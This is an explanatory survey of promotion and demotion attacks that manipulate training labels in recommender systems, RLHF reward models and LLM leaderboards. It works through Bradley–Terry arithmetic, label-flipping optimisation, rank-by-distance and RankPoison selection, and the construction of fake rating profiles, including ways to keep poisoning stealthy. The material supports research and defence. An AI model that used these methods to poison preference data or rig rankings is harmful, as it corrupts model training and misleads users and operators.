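# Promotion and demotion attacks on ranking systems: raising or lowering an item's score by manipulating training labels

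## How rankings are learned, and what the attacker changes

Promotion and demotion attacks are attempts to move an item up or down a ranking by manipulating the human judgements from which a system learns that ranking. The item can be a film in a streaming catalogue, a product in an online shop, a chatbot's possible answer, or a chatbot on a public leaderboard. All these rankings are based on records of what people chose or liked, and many services accept such records from anyone who opens an account. Researchers have studied this weakness since the early 2000s, first in recommender systems and more recently in the training and ranking of language models.

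Each of these systems uses software to fit a scoring function to labels, which are recorded human judgements. The function gives every item a score, and sorting the items by score produces the ranking. A recommender computes a separate score for each pair of user and item, so two customers of the same shop see different lists, while a leaderboard has one list for everyone. The attacker changes some of the labels but not the software. The operator then fits the scoring function as usual, and the target item (the one whose rank the attacker wants to change) ranks higher or lower than it otherwise would.

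### From labels to scores

The most familiar label is a rating, such as one to five stars. A recommender stores ratings in a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. Most cells stay empty because most people rate few items, and the recommender predicts the missing ratings.

Many services also record interactions such as clicks, views and purchases, which *Manipulating Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes as data that users generate passively. These interactions are plentiful, but *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (Hu, Koren and Volinsky, 2008) points out that they contain little evidence of dislike, because a person who never bought a book may hate it or may never have heard of it.

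In a pairwise comparison, someone sees two items and records which is better. Language model developers collect comparisons between two answers to the same question, and votes on language model leaderboards are also pairwise comparisons.

A neighbour-based recommender predicts a missing rating from the ratings of similar users. Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, tested a version that takes the 20 users who have rated the item and whose past ratings correlate best with those of the user in question. It then computes

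p(u, i) = m(u) + Σ w(u, v) · [r(v, i) − m(v)] / Σ |w(u, v)|

where p(u, i) is the predicted rating of item i by user u, m is a user's average rating, r(v, i) is the rating that neighbour v gave the item, and w is the correlation between the two users. A neighbour who averages 3.6 stars and gives the film 5 pulls the prediction up by 1.4 stars, multiplied by that neighbour's share of the total weight. So anyone who can pass for a neighbour has a say in the result. An item-based variant looks for similar items instead, and predicts from the user's own ratings of those.

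Sites that record only visits can work in a related way. Yang, Gong and Cai (2017) studied one such design in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*. The similarity of two items is the number of times people visited both, divided by a function of how often people visited each.

Matrix factorisation describes each user and each item with a short list of numbers, called factors, instead of searching for neighbours. It predicts a user's rating of an item by multiplying their matching factors and adding the products. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, explain that a factor for films may correspond to something recognisable, such as depth of character development, or to nothing a person could name. The software picks the factors that minimise the squared errors on the known ratings, usually with a penalty on large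 factors, and then uses them to predict the missing ratings. A false rating shifts the item's factors, which changes its predicted rating for many users.

For comparisons the usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model. If item A has score a and item B has score b, the model puts the chance that a person prefers A at

P(A beats B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

An item's chance of winning a comparison depends only on the difference between the two scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% with a lead of 1, and about 88% with a lead of 2. Leaderboards often display the scores on the scale of Elo, the chess rating system. LMArena, a large public leaderboard for language models, does this, as Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) note in *Leaderboard Hacking*. LMArena still calculates the scores with Bradley–Terry, which weights every comparison equally, whereas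 true Elo ratings give more weight to recent ones.

Operators find the scores by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. Let o be 1 if A won the comparison, 0 if B won, and 0.5 for a tie. The software minimises

L = − Σ [ o · log P(A beats B) + (1 − o) · log P(B beats A) ]

over all comparisons. Differentiating this shows what a single label does. Each comparison pushes A's score by o − P(A beats B) and B's score by the same amount in the other direction. A result that the current scores already predicted hardly moves them, and an upset moves them a good deal. The fit settles where the pushes cancel. On a leaderboard, that is the point where every model's expected number of wins equals its recorded number.

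A leaderboard fits a separate score for each model, whereas a reward model scores every answer with the same function, typically a neural network that takes an answer and returns a number. Comparisons between some answers therefore also determine the scores of answers that nobody has compared. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where they train a language model to produce answers that score highly. False comparisons can thus change the language model's behaviour even though it isn't trained on them directly.

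### From push and nuke to promotion and demotion

O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre argued in *Promoting Recommendations* (2002) that researchers had measured the accuracy of recommenders but neglected their robustness to malicious users. The word "promoting" was in the literature from the start, but "push attack" and "nuke attack" became the common names in recommender research during the 2000s, with "shilling" as the general term. Lam and Riedl wrote that attackers "push" an item so that more users see it and "nuke" an item so that fewer do. They credited O'Mahony's group with earlier experiments of both kinds.

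The current names come from computer security. Yang and colleagues defined a promotion attack as one that makes a system recommend the target item to as many users as possible, and a demotion attack as one that makes it do so to as few as possible. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied both terms to reward models, where promotion means raising the target's learned score relative to those of other outcomes. Their examples of demotion are a firm that wants a competitor's product to look less attractive and a malicious actor who wants a chatbot to withhold information about vaccines.

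*Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2018) treats demotion as a special case of promotion, because a recommendation list has a fixed length and an attacker who promotes enough other items crowds the target out. This may be the main way to demote an item on services that learn only from clicks, since nobody can record a negative click. With star ratings or comparisons, the attacker can also mark the target down directly.

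### What the attacker can do and know

Injection adds new false labels, usually through fake accounts. Fang and colleagues allow the attacker at most m fake users, each of whom rates the target and at most n other items. They limit the other items because genuine users rate few items, so an account that rated thousands would stand out. The extra ratings are meant to make the fake account resemble real ones, and the section on fake rating profiles covers methods for choosing them.

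Label flipping reverses labels already in the dataset. Wu and colleagues let the attacker reverse at most B comparisons but not alter the items in them, because the operator normally picks the items in advance. They say the attacker could reverse labels by signing up as a paid annotator, bribing existing annotators, or infecting users' devices with software that answers for them. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) has the same restriction, with a dataset of fixed size and, in one version, at most K flips. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) instead studies the minimum number of flips needed to steer a reward model to a target the attacker chooses.

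By the Bradley–Terry arithmetic above, flipping a recorded loss into a win pushes the target's score up more than injecting a new win does. Suppose the current scores give the target a 90% chance of winning some comparison. An injected win adds an upward push of 0.1, which is small because the model already predicted a win. A flip adds the same 0.1 and also removes a downward push of 0.9, for a total change of 1. If the target's chance is 5%, an injected win adds 0.95, nearly as much as a flip. These figures apply to the current scores, before refitting changes them, but they suggest that access to existing labels matters most to someone promoting an item that already does well.

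An attacker on a public leaderboard manipulates the ranking by casting votes, which is formally a kind of injection. The platform chooses which two models the voter sees and hides their names, so the attacker has to work out which model wrote which answer before a false vote is useful. Votes between two models other than the target can also help, because a rival's loss can lift the target above it. Fleisig and colleagues count these among their strategic votes.

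Every formulation sets a budget, the largest number or share of labels or fake users the attacker can control. Budgets in different units aren't directly comparable, because 1% of users, 1% of comparisons and 1% of votes give the attacker different amounts of influence and probably take different amounts of work. Lam and Riedl added between 25 and 100 fake users to a film dataset with 7,463 genuine ones, an increase of at most 1.3%. But each fake user rated all 3,404 films, so the largest attack added about 340,000 ratings to a dataset of about a million. Wu and colleagues count comparisons, and mostly vary the budget between 1% and 10% of them. Fleisig and colleagues count votes, up to 10,000 in a dataset of just over 100,000.

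Attackers also differ in how much they know about the system. The taxonomy of machine learning attacks from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and model design. Few real attackers know this much, but analysts assume it to find the worst case. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals, and a gray-box attacker falls in between.

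Wu and colleagues apply the distinction between white-box and black-box access separately to the model and to the data. With black-box data, their attacker sees and can change only part of the dataset. Even with a white-box model, the attacker does not know the random values from which training starts. Yang and colleagues grade an attacker's knowledge by what could leak from a website. Their strongest attacker has the full record of joint visits, the middle one has the published recommendation lists and view counts, and the weakest has only the lists. An attacker who cannot see the real model can use a substitute model to choose which labels to change.

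### Attacks with other aims

Some attackers want to make a recommender's results worse overall. Lam and Riedl listed this as a third intent beside push and nuke, aimed at making users stop trusting the system. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, call it system degradation and expect it from competing platforms, whereas they expect targeted promotion and demotion from individual vendors. Wu and colleagues observe that most research on flipped labels in classifiers has likewise tried to maximise the model's errors. Someone promoting one film among thousands, however, has no use for lower accuracy, which only makes the attack more likely to be discovered.

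Once the operator has trained on the false labels, a promotion attack needs nothing more from the attacker, and the target scores higher whenever the system ranks it. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and must later put the same pattern into an input, because the model misbehaves only when the pattern is present. NIST describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training data and test data.

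Sellers can also rewrite an item's text so that an unchanged scoring function ranks it higher. Nguyen and colleagues contrast a doctored product listing, or a temporary change to one user's browsing history, with false reviews and purchase records that enter the training data. False labels change the function itself, and the change can affect many users over a long period.

### Measuring success and stealth

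For recommenders, the standard measure is the hit ratio, the share of genuine users whose top-N recommendations contain the target item. A large relative increase can mislead, because an unpopular item's hit ratio starts very close to zero. Fang and colleagues report a case in which fake users equal to 1% of the genuine ones raised an unpopular item's hit ratio about 580-fold. In another of their comparisons, the stronger attack raised an unpopular item's hit ratio to 0.4%.

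Older work often reports prediction shift, the average change in the target's predicted rating. Lam and Riedl objected that moving a film from 2 stars to 3 matters far less than moving it from 4 to 5, because only the second change is likely to put the film among the recommendations users see. On MovieLens, the film site they ran, half of all recommendation searches ended within the first 40 titles.

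For reward models, an attack's success rate is the share of comparison outcomes that the target outscores in promotion, or scores below in demotion. To make the task as hard as possible, Wu and colleagues tried to promote the outcome that the clean reward model scored lowest and demote the one it scored highest, so a success rate of 100% means that the target moved from one end of the ranking to the other. The success rate measures only order. A target that scores slightly above every rival gets the same 100% as one that scores far above them, though a language model trained on the scores might respond quite differently to the two.

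Leaderboard studies report the change in a model's rank. Fleisig and colleagues found that strategic voting could raise a model by up to 20 places among the 55 in their data. The number of places gained from a given number of votes depends on how close the neighbouring scores are, and a model in third place can rise by at most two. They therefore report the change in Elo score as well.

The last measure is stealth. Wu and colleagues call an attack stealthy if test accuracy does not fall much, where test accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which the scoring function ranks the preferred item higher. They check this after the attack and do not impose it as a constraint. An attack that leaves accuracy steady evades one common check, but an operator may have others. Lam and Riedl had made a similar check on predicted ratings and found that the average error never rose by more than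 0.023 stars on a five-star scale. Yet their fake users rated every film in the catalogue, so counting the ratings per account would have exposed them.

Wu and colleagues argue that a drop of over ten per cent need not discredit a preference dataset, because people disagree so much anyway. They may overestimate how large a drop an attacker could cause unnoticed, since an operator who compares each training run with the last would probably notice one of that size, whatever its cause.

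Still, the reason they give is sound, and it sets preference labels apart from most other training data. A reviewer can see that a photograph of a cat has been wrongly labelled a dog, but cannot tell whether someone who chose the duller of two answers preferred it. A false preference label does not report what the labeller thought, which the dataset does not record. Wu and colleagues conclude that even people who screen the data by hand cannot reliably pick out the false labels.

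Some flipped labels can be checked directly. In the experiments with simulated robots, the simulator's reward decided which of two movements won, so anyone with access to the simulator could find a flipped label by running the comparison again. Two answers to a sum can be checked in a similar way. Films, household goods and most chatbot answers have no such test, so the operator has to look for suspicious patterns across many labels, such as accounts that agree with one another too often.

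## Choosing which labels to change

An attacker who can change only a limited number of labels has to decide which ones to change. This is easy when there are only two items, because the useful labels are the comparisons between them. The attacker still has to choose whether to flip, add or delete labels.

### Flips, additions and deletions

Suppose people have compared a target c with a rival x 100 times, and c won 30 times. Under the Bradley–Terry model, c's score minus x's is ln(30/70) = −0.85. c overtakes x once it has more wins than losses.

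| Change | Labels needed | Wins and losses afterwards | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip losses into wins | 21 | 51 and 49 | +0.04 |
| Add wins | 41 | 71 and 70 | +0.01 |
| Delete losses | 41 | 30 and 29 | +0.03 |

Flipping a loss to a win changes the margin by two because it removes a loss and adds a win. Adding a win or deleting a loss changes it by one. *A Tale of HodgeRank and Spectral Method* (2022) treats larger sets of items similarly, expressing every attack as increases and decreases in the weight of each possible comparison.

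The factor of two is exact only for reaching a tie. Past a tie, each added win has less effect, because the model already gives c a better than even chance of winning. Suppose the attacker wants c to lead by as much as it used to trail, a gap of +0.85, which means a 70% chance of winning. At that gap, an added win raises c's score by 0.3, a deleted loss by 0.7 and a flip by 1, so the attacker needs 40 flips, 58 deletions or 134 added wins.

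A flip contributes 1 regardless of the gap between the two items' scores. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* gives a general version of this result for linear reward models, which score an item by a weighted sum of its features. In these models, flipping a label shifts the gradient of the training loss by the difference between the two items' feature vectors. This shift doesn't depend on the current weights, as it would in a neural network.

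Few attackers can delete other people's labels, so deletion is more useful as a robustness check. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) tests whether removing a small share of the comparisons, such as 1%, changes the order of the models.

### The two-level problem

Most attackers face a harder choice than which of c's losses to flip. With a reward model, comparisons between other answers matter too, and the target need not appear in the dataset. The effect of one flip also depends on all the other labels, because the operator fits the model to the whole dataset. To know exactly what a set of flips does, the attacker would have to train a model on the altered data and see where the target ranks.

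Wu and colleagues express this as a two-level optimisation problem. In the outer problem the attacker picks the label changes, and in the inner problem the operator fits the scoring function to the changed data. Let comparison i be between items aᵢ and bᵢ, with a label oᵢ of 1 if aᵢ won and 0 if bᵢ won. The attacker's change δᵢ is −1, 0 or 1, and at most B of the changes can be nonzero. The operator then trains on the labels oᵢ + δᵢ. For a set C of targets, the attacker's problem is to

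maximise F(δ) = Σ Pr[ R(c) ≥ R(x) ], summing over the targets c in C,

where R is the reward model whose parameters θ minimise the Bradley–Terry loss L on the changed labels.

(The published formula mistakenly has the operator maximising the loss, but the description of the algorithm correctly has the operator minimising it.) The item x is drawn at random from P, the distribution of items that the target will be ranked against in future. With a single target, F is the probability that the target scores at least as high as x.

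The attacker cannot calculate F, because nobody knows P. A shop may one day have to choose between showing the target and showing a product that has only just become popular. Wu and colleagues assume that the pairs in the dataset are independent draws from the same distribution as future ones, so that existing items can stand in for those to come. The attacker takes a sample x₁ to x_N, in practice from the dataset under attack, and maximises a count instead:

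F̂(δ) = Σ Σ 1[ R(c) ≥ R(xᵢ) ], summing over the targets and the N sampled items.

The term 1[…] is 1 if the target scores at least as high as the sampled item and 0 otherwise. For a single target, dividing the count by N gives the success rate on the sample. The only change in a demotion attack is that the attacker minimises this quantity instead of maximising it.

Trying every possible set of flips is infeasible because each set would need its own training run. The smallest datasets in these experiments have 1,250 comparisons, so a budget of 1% allows 12 flips, and there are about 3 × 10²⁸ ways to choose them.

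There is probably no efficient method that always finds the best set either. *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization* (2019) notes that two-level problems are NP-hard even when the outer objective is linear and the inner one quadratic, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* reports that, for linear scores, even deciding whether some set of flips produces a chosen result is NP-hard. Attackers therefore have to use approximations.

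### A gradient for labels

Software usually tackles large optimisation problems with a gradient, which measures how the objective would respond to a small change in each variable. The software repeatedly calculates the gradient and makes small changes that improve the objective. The attacker's problem has no usable gradient as it stands, because F̂ changes in steps, each label is either flipped or not, and labels affect the target only through a training run.

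The steps arise because the count changes only when the target's score passes that of a sampled item. Between those points, a small change in the scores has no effect on it, and the gradient is zero. Wu and colleagues replace the count with a smooth surrogate, which for a single target is

U(δ) = R(c) − (1/N) Σ R(xᵢ),

the target's score minus the average score of the sample. With several targets they add up these differences.

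The surrogate U can favour the wrong flips because it is based on the rivals' average score, not the target's rank. Suppose the target scores 1.0 and each of three rivals scores 1.1. Raising the target by 0.2 puts it above all three and raises U by 0.2. Lowering one rival by 3 raises U by 1, although the target passes only that rival. An attacker who uses U to choose flips may therefore use part of the budget on score changes that don't affect the order.

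Wu and colleagues first relax the discrete labels by letting δᵢ take any value between −1 and 1, as long as oᵢ + δᵢ stays between 0 and 1. A label can then temporarily become 0.3 of a win, and the Bradley–Terry loss accepts such values without modification. After taking gradient steps, they convert the result back to discrete labels by rounding the B largest changes to full flips and setting the rest to zero. The result always stays within the budget, but it may not be the best set of B flips, because many small changes that work together can lose their effect when most of them are set to zero.

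Earlier gradient attacks mostly avoided the problem of discrete labels by changing the features of training examples, which can vary continuously. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023), for instance, fixes the labels of the poisoned examples in advance and optimises their features. An attacker who flips preference labels has to leave the features fixed and choose which labels to change.

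That leaves the training run. The attacker needs to know how the fitted parameters θ would respond to a small change in label i, ideally without training again. Wu and colleagues use the implicit function theorem, a result from calculus. When training has finished, the loss is at a minimum and its gradient with respect to θ is zero. If a label changes slightly, θ must move by just enough to make the gradient zero again. This gives

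dθ/dδ = − H⁻¹ · d(∇L)/dδ,

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss and H is its Hessian, the table of its second derivatives. The Hessian measures how firmly the data hold the parameters in place. For the Bradley–Terry loss, the formula works out as

dθ/dδᵢ = H⁻¹ [ ∇R(aᵢ) − ∇R(bᵢ) ],

where ∇R(a) is the direction in which the parameters would have to move to raise a's score fastest. Moving label i towards a win for aᵢ therefore pushes the parameters towards a higher score for aᵢ and a lower one for bᵢ, and the inverse Hessian shrinks the push along directions that many other comparisons already pin down. Multiplying by the gradient of U shows how much the change helps the target.

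We can check this formula on the example with two items. The gap is the only parameter, and its Hessian is 100 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 21, so the formula predicts that one flip will move the gap by 1/21, or 0.048. Refitting the model with 31 wins and 69 losses moves it by 0.047. The estimate is less accurate for many flips at once. It takes 21 flips for the lower item to overtake the other, while 0.048 per flip implies 18. The Hessian grows to 25 as the scores draw level, so each flip moves the gap less than the last.

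This approach to poisoning is older than reward models. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning attacks, describes its use against support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, to maximise their errors on validation data. The same inverse Hessian appears in influence functions, which analysts use to find the votes that most affect a leaderboard.

### Where the gradient breaks down

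For large models, the main obstacle is the size of the Hessian. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* reports that inverting it takes time proportional to d³ and memory proportional to d², where d is the number of parameters. A network with a million parameters, small by current standards, has a Hessian with 10¹² entries.

Approximating the result avoids writing out the whole table, but it can also be slow. Wu and colleagues tried the conjugate gradient method, which solves for the product they need by successive approximation. A single attack took about 12 hours on comparisons of play in Atari video games and about 5 hours on product recommendations. Compressing the inputs worked better. For Atari, they reduced each game image to 20 numbers using principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising long lists of numbers with short ones. They then chose which labels to flip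 by attacking a small network that took these numbers as input.

*How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (2020) notes that the formula also assumes a strongly convex inner problem, which implies a single minimum, and a Hessian that is invertible everywhere. Neural networks do not meet these assumptions. A network's loss can have many minima, and the random starting values affect which one the operator's training reaches, so flips that work for one minimum may fail for another. The paper's method therefore resets the network every few steps while optimising the poisoned data.

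Wu and colleagues run their attack from several random starting points, average the suggested changes, and flip the B labels with the largest averages. In their algorithm listing, they compute the gradient right after random initialisation and treat training the network first as a separate variant. The implicit derivative is exact only once training has reached a minimum, so if their main version skips that training, its gradient is at best a rough estimate of how a trained model would respond.

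In the simulated-robot experiments, the variant with prior training hardly worked, and Wu and colleagues suspect that it was too sensitive to the starting point. For a linear recommender, the same variant did better than averaging over random starts. This fits the theory, since the Bradley–Terry loss of a linear model is convex and so has no misleading local minima.

### Shortcuts for linear scores

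When scores are linear and features are fixed, flipping a label changes the gradient of the training loss by a fixed vector, so the attacker can choose flips by adding vectors. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* uses this against direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The attacker first chooses the parameters the trained model should have and calculates the gradient of the clean training loss there. Training will end at those parameters only if the gradient after the flips is zero, so the attacker looks for flips whose vectors cancel the clean gradient.

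The paper has two methods for choosing which labels to flip. The greedy method picks the comparison whose vector lines up best with what remains to be cancelled, subtracts that vector, and repeats until the budget runs out or little remains. The other method uses lattice reduction, a technique for finding short combinations of vectors, to look for the smallest set of flips. In a test with 50 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, both methods found the same seven flips, the greedy one in about 0.0001 seconds and the lattice one in about 0.7 seconds. However, the experimenters had built the target from seven randomly chosen flips, so they knew an exact solution existed, whereas an attacker with an arbitrary target can't be sure that one does.

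The fixed vectors also imply a minimum number of flips. If no item's feature vector is longer than 1, each flip can shift the gradient by at most 2β, where β is a setting in DPO, so an attacker who has to cancel a gradient of length G needs at least G/(2β) flips. This minimum applies to an attacker who wants particular parameters. An attacker promoting one answer can accept any parameters that rank it first, and may need fewer flips.

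*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* takes an existing label-flipping attack and removes unnecessary flips. A linear reward model with n features depends on the labels only through n weighted sums, one for each feature. When there are far more comparisons than features, many different sets of labels produce the same sums and hence the same reward model. The method uses convex optimisation to find the set that needs the fewest flips, and it works however the attacker chose the original flips. The reduction is greatest when there are few features relative to comparisons.

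The proof assumes that the attacker can set each label to any probability between 0 and 1, and that the operator does not retrain the features. With m annotations per pair, a real attacker can only set the probability to multiples of 1/m. With one annotation per pair, the only possible values are 0 and 1, so the attacker has to round the solution, and the rounded labels may not give exactly the same reward model.

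### Ranking comparisons by distance

Wu and colleagues also tested rank-by-distance, a family of methods that needs much less computation. The attacker finds the comparisons involving items most similar to the target and flips their labels so that those items win in a promotion attack or lose in a demotion attack. A reward model tends to give similar items similar scores, so the target's score rises or falls with theirs.

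The variants differ in how they measure similarity:

- RBD-Norm uses the distance between the items' input features, such as the pixels of a game image or a numerical summary of a product's text.
- RBD-Embedding uses the distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a trained model represents the items internally.
- RBD-Reward uses the difference between the items' scores.

The gradient formula suggests why the first two often work. With linear scores, ∇R(a) is simply the item's feature vector φ(a). If the attacker also ignores the Hessian, then turning a loss for aᵢ against bᵢ into a win raises the target's score in proportion to

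φ(c) · [ φ(aᵢ) − φ(bᵢ) ].

For feature vectors of similar length, this quantity is large when aᵢ resembles the target and bᵢ does not. A rule that uses only the distance between aᵢ and the target ignores whether bᵢ also resembles the target. If both items are nearly identical to the target, flipping the label raises one item's score and lowers the other's, and the target's score hardly changes.

Similarity in score is a weaker guide, because two products can have the same score and nothing else in common. But no single measure of distance is best for every dataset. RBD-Norm did clearly better than RBD-Reward in the recommendation experiments, but which of them did better varied between the Atari games. On answers from language models, RBD-Reward and RBD-Embedding performed about equally.

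These methods require little knowledge. RBD-Norm requires the items and their labels, but not the reward model's design, training procedure or random starting values. RBD-Embedding and RBD-Reward also require a trained model, but only to calculate distances. None of these methods needs a Hessian or repeated training runs, and they were the only ones Wu and colleagues could use on the seven-billion-parameter language model LLaMA-7B.

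A dishonest annotator could follow much the same rule without software by favouring whichever answer looks more like the target. The annotator sees only some of the comparisons, however, and cannot pick the best ones from the whole dataset. Wu and colleagues regard the rule's simplicity as a reason to take the threat seriously, since the people who supply the labels are themselves possible attackers.

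*RLHFPoison* (2023) describes RankPoison, another selection method that needs little compute, for an attacker who wants a language model to write longer answers. The method starts with comparisons where flipping the label would favour the longer answer. It keeps the pairs whose scores from the clean reward model are closest, measured by |R(a) − R(b)|, and from these selects the pairs with the largest difference in length.

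The filter keeps pairs for which flipping the label makes little difference to the clean model's loss. For a single comparison, a flip changes that loss by exactly |R(a) − R(b)|, so a false label on a pair with close scores doesn't stand out as an error. An operator who tries to remove false labels by dropping the comparisons with the highest loss could therefore miss it. With linear scores, preferring close pairs doesn't weaken the attacker's initial push, because the shift in the gradient depends only on the difference between the items' features.

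### How far the sample-size theorem reaches

All of these methods choose flips with the help of existing items, while the attacker wants the target to beat future ones. Wu and colleagues prove a theorem that connects the two. Suppose the possible scoring functions form a vector space of dimension d, and let ε be the error the attacker will tolerate and γ the acceptable chance of an unlucky sample. If the number of sampled items N is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − γ the best value of the sample objective, expressed as a share, is within ε of the best value of the true objective. The required N grows roughly as

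[ d · ln(1/ε) + ln(1/γ) ] / ε².

The theorem's constants are large, so for d = 20, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.05 it requires about 1.3 million samples. The datasets in the experiments have between 1,250 and 30,000 comparisons. A smaller sample may still represent future items well, because bounds of this kind allow for the worst case, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

The theorem's assumption that the scoring functions form a vector space also excludes most of the models that Wu and colleagues attacked. In a vector space, the sum of any two functions must also be a member. Linear scoring functions satisfy this, because adding two weighted sums of the same features gives another. Neural networks of a fixed size generally do not, because reproducing the sum of two networks can take a larger network. The theorem therefore covers the linear recommender but not the networks used for robots, games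 and product recommendations, or the reward model based on LLaMA-7B.

A similar theorem for networks is possible if another measure of complexity replaces d. One such measure is the VC-dimension, the largest number of points that a class of functions can divide into two groups in every possible way. In *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) proved that the VC-dimension of networks built from piecewise linear units, such as the common ReLU, is at most of the order of W · L · log W, where W is the number of weights and L the number of layers. They also showed that their bounds hold for the pseudodimension, the corresponding measure for functions that return a number, as reward models do.

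Finite complexity is enough for a guarantee in principle, but the required sample can be very large. For a network with 1,000 weights and three layers, W · L · log W is about 20,000, a thousand times the d in the example above. The required sample grows almost in proportion to d, so the attacker would need more than a billion items.

Even where it applies, the theorem compares only optimal values, so it would still hold if the budget were so small that the best attack on the sample and the best attack on future items both failed. It also provides no guarantee for the flips an attacker actually finds, because the gradient method maximises a surrogate and rounds the result, and the distance methods do not solve the optimisation problem. Wu and colleagues list as a contribution an analysis demonstrating that the attacks work outside the sample, but the theorem does not establish this. The theorem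 justifies using existing items as stand-ins for future ones, and the evidence that the attacks work has to come from experiments.

The assumption that future items resemble past ones can also fail. A shop's catalogue changes, and a language model in training gradually produces answers unlike those in the original comparisons. A target that outscores everything in the old dataset may then be ranked against items that even a large attacker's sample did not represent.

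## Fake rating profiles in neighbour-based recommenders

An attacker who opens fake accounts on a rating site can choose every rating they give. Besides a false rating for the target item, the accounts need plausible ratings of other items to pass for neighbours of genuine users. Researchers developed the standard methods for this in the mid-2000s, mostly using film ratings from MovieLens.

### The four parts of a profile

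A profile is one user's row in the table of ratings. Williams (2006), in *Profile Injection Attack Detection for Securing Collaborative Recommender Systems*, divides a fake profile into four parts:

- The target item gets the highest possible rating in a promotion attack and the lowest in a demotion attack.
- The selected items are a small set that the attacker picks deliberately, usually because the users they want to reach like them. Some profiles have none.
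- The filler items are a random set whose ratings bring the profile up to a useful length.
- All other items stay unrated.

Researchers describe an attack's scale by its attack size, which is the number of fake profiles as a percentage of genuine users, and its filler size, which is the share of the catalogue that each profile rates. Adding ratings to a profile takes little effort because software can enter them, but a site can make new accounts harder to create by requiring a human step at registration. *Effective Attack Models for Shilling Item-Based Collaborative Filtering Systems* (Mobasher, Burke and colleagues, 2005) also considers the effort of learning enough about the site's ratings to write a convincing profile.

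### An example with one neighbour

Suppose a recommender predicts Alice's rating of the target from the single user whose ratings correlate best with hers.

| User | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Target | Correlation with Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 | ? | |
| Closest genuine user | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.68 |
| Fake profile | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0.87 |

The correlation depends on how far each rating lies from that user's average over the four items. Alice averages 3.25, so her deviations are 1.75, −0.25, 0.75 and −2.25. The genuine user's are 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25, and the fake profile's are 1.25, −0.75, 0.25 and −0.75. The recommender multiplies Alice's deviations by the other user's, adds the products, and divides by the square root of the two sums of squares multiplied together:

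genuine user: 1.75 / √(8.75 × 0.75) = 0.68

fake profile: 4.25 / √(8.75 × 2.75) = 0.87

The fake profile is now the nearest neighbour, although it gave item 4 a 3 where Alice gave it a 1. If the recommender copies the nearest neighbour's rating, its prediction for the target item rises from 2 to 5.

The prediction formula given earlier also corrects for how generously each neighbour rates. Over all five items, the genuine user averages 3 and the fake profile averages 4. With only one neighbour, the weights cancel, so replacing the genuine user with the fake profile raises the prediction from 3.25 + (2 − 3) = 2.25 to 3.25 + (5 − 4) = 4.25.

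Because of this correction, a fake profile with low ratings for the other items raises the target's predicted rating more than one with high ratings. Ratings of 3, 1, 2 and 1 for the four items would correlate with Alice's just as well, at 0.87. But with a 5 for the target, that profile would average only 2.4, and the formula would give 3.25 + 2.6 = 5.85, which is above the top of the scale.

A real attacker normally can't see Alice's ratings and wants to reach thousands of users, so the fake profile has to resemble many people at once.

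### Four ways to fill a profile

| Profile | Selected items | Filler ratings | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | Random, around the average of all ratings | The overall average and spread |
| Average | None | Random, around each item's own average | The average rating of every filler item |
| Bandwagon | Very popular items, rated highest | As in the random profile | Which items are popular, and the overall average |
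| Segment | Items that a chosen group likes, rated highest | The lowest rating | What that group likes |

A random profile resembles a genuine user only by chance, but this happens fairly often when an attacker has many profiles. The user-based recommender that Lam and Riedl tested ignored anyone whose correlation with the user was below 0.1. If two sets of ratings are independent, their correlation over n shared films varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. For a user with 134 ratings, the average in their data, roughly one random profile in eight would exceed 0.1.

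Average profiles do better because people partly agree about which films are good, so someone who rates every film near its average correlates a little with almost everybody. Collecting the averages takes work, but Lam and Riedl noted that MovieLens readily provided them and the Internet Movie Database published similar ones. Mobasher and colleagues report that averages for a small subset of the films were enough against user-based recommenders.

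A bandwagon profile resembles real users' profiles because it includes high ratings for bestsellers. A recommender can compare two users only on items that both have rated, and nearly everyone has rated some of the bestsellers. An attacker can identify these items without access to the site's data. The profile still needs filler ratings, because a profile of only 5s has no variation and therefore no correlation with anyone. Against user-based recommenders, bandwagon profiles did nearly as well as average-attack profiles.

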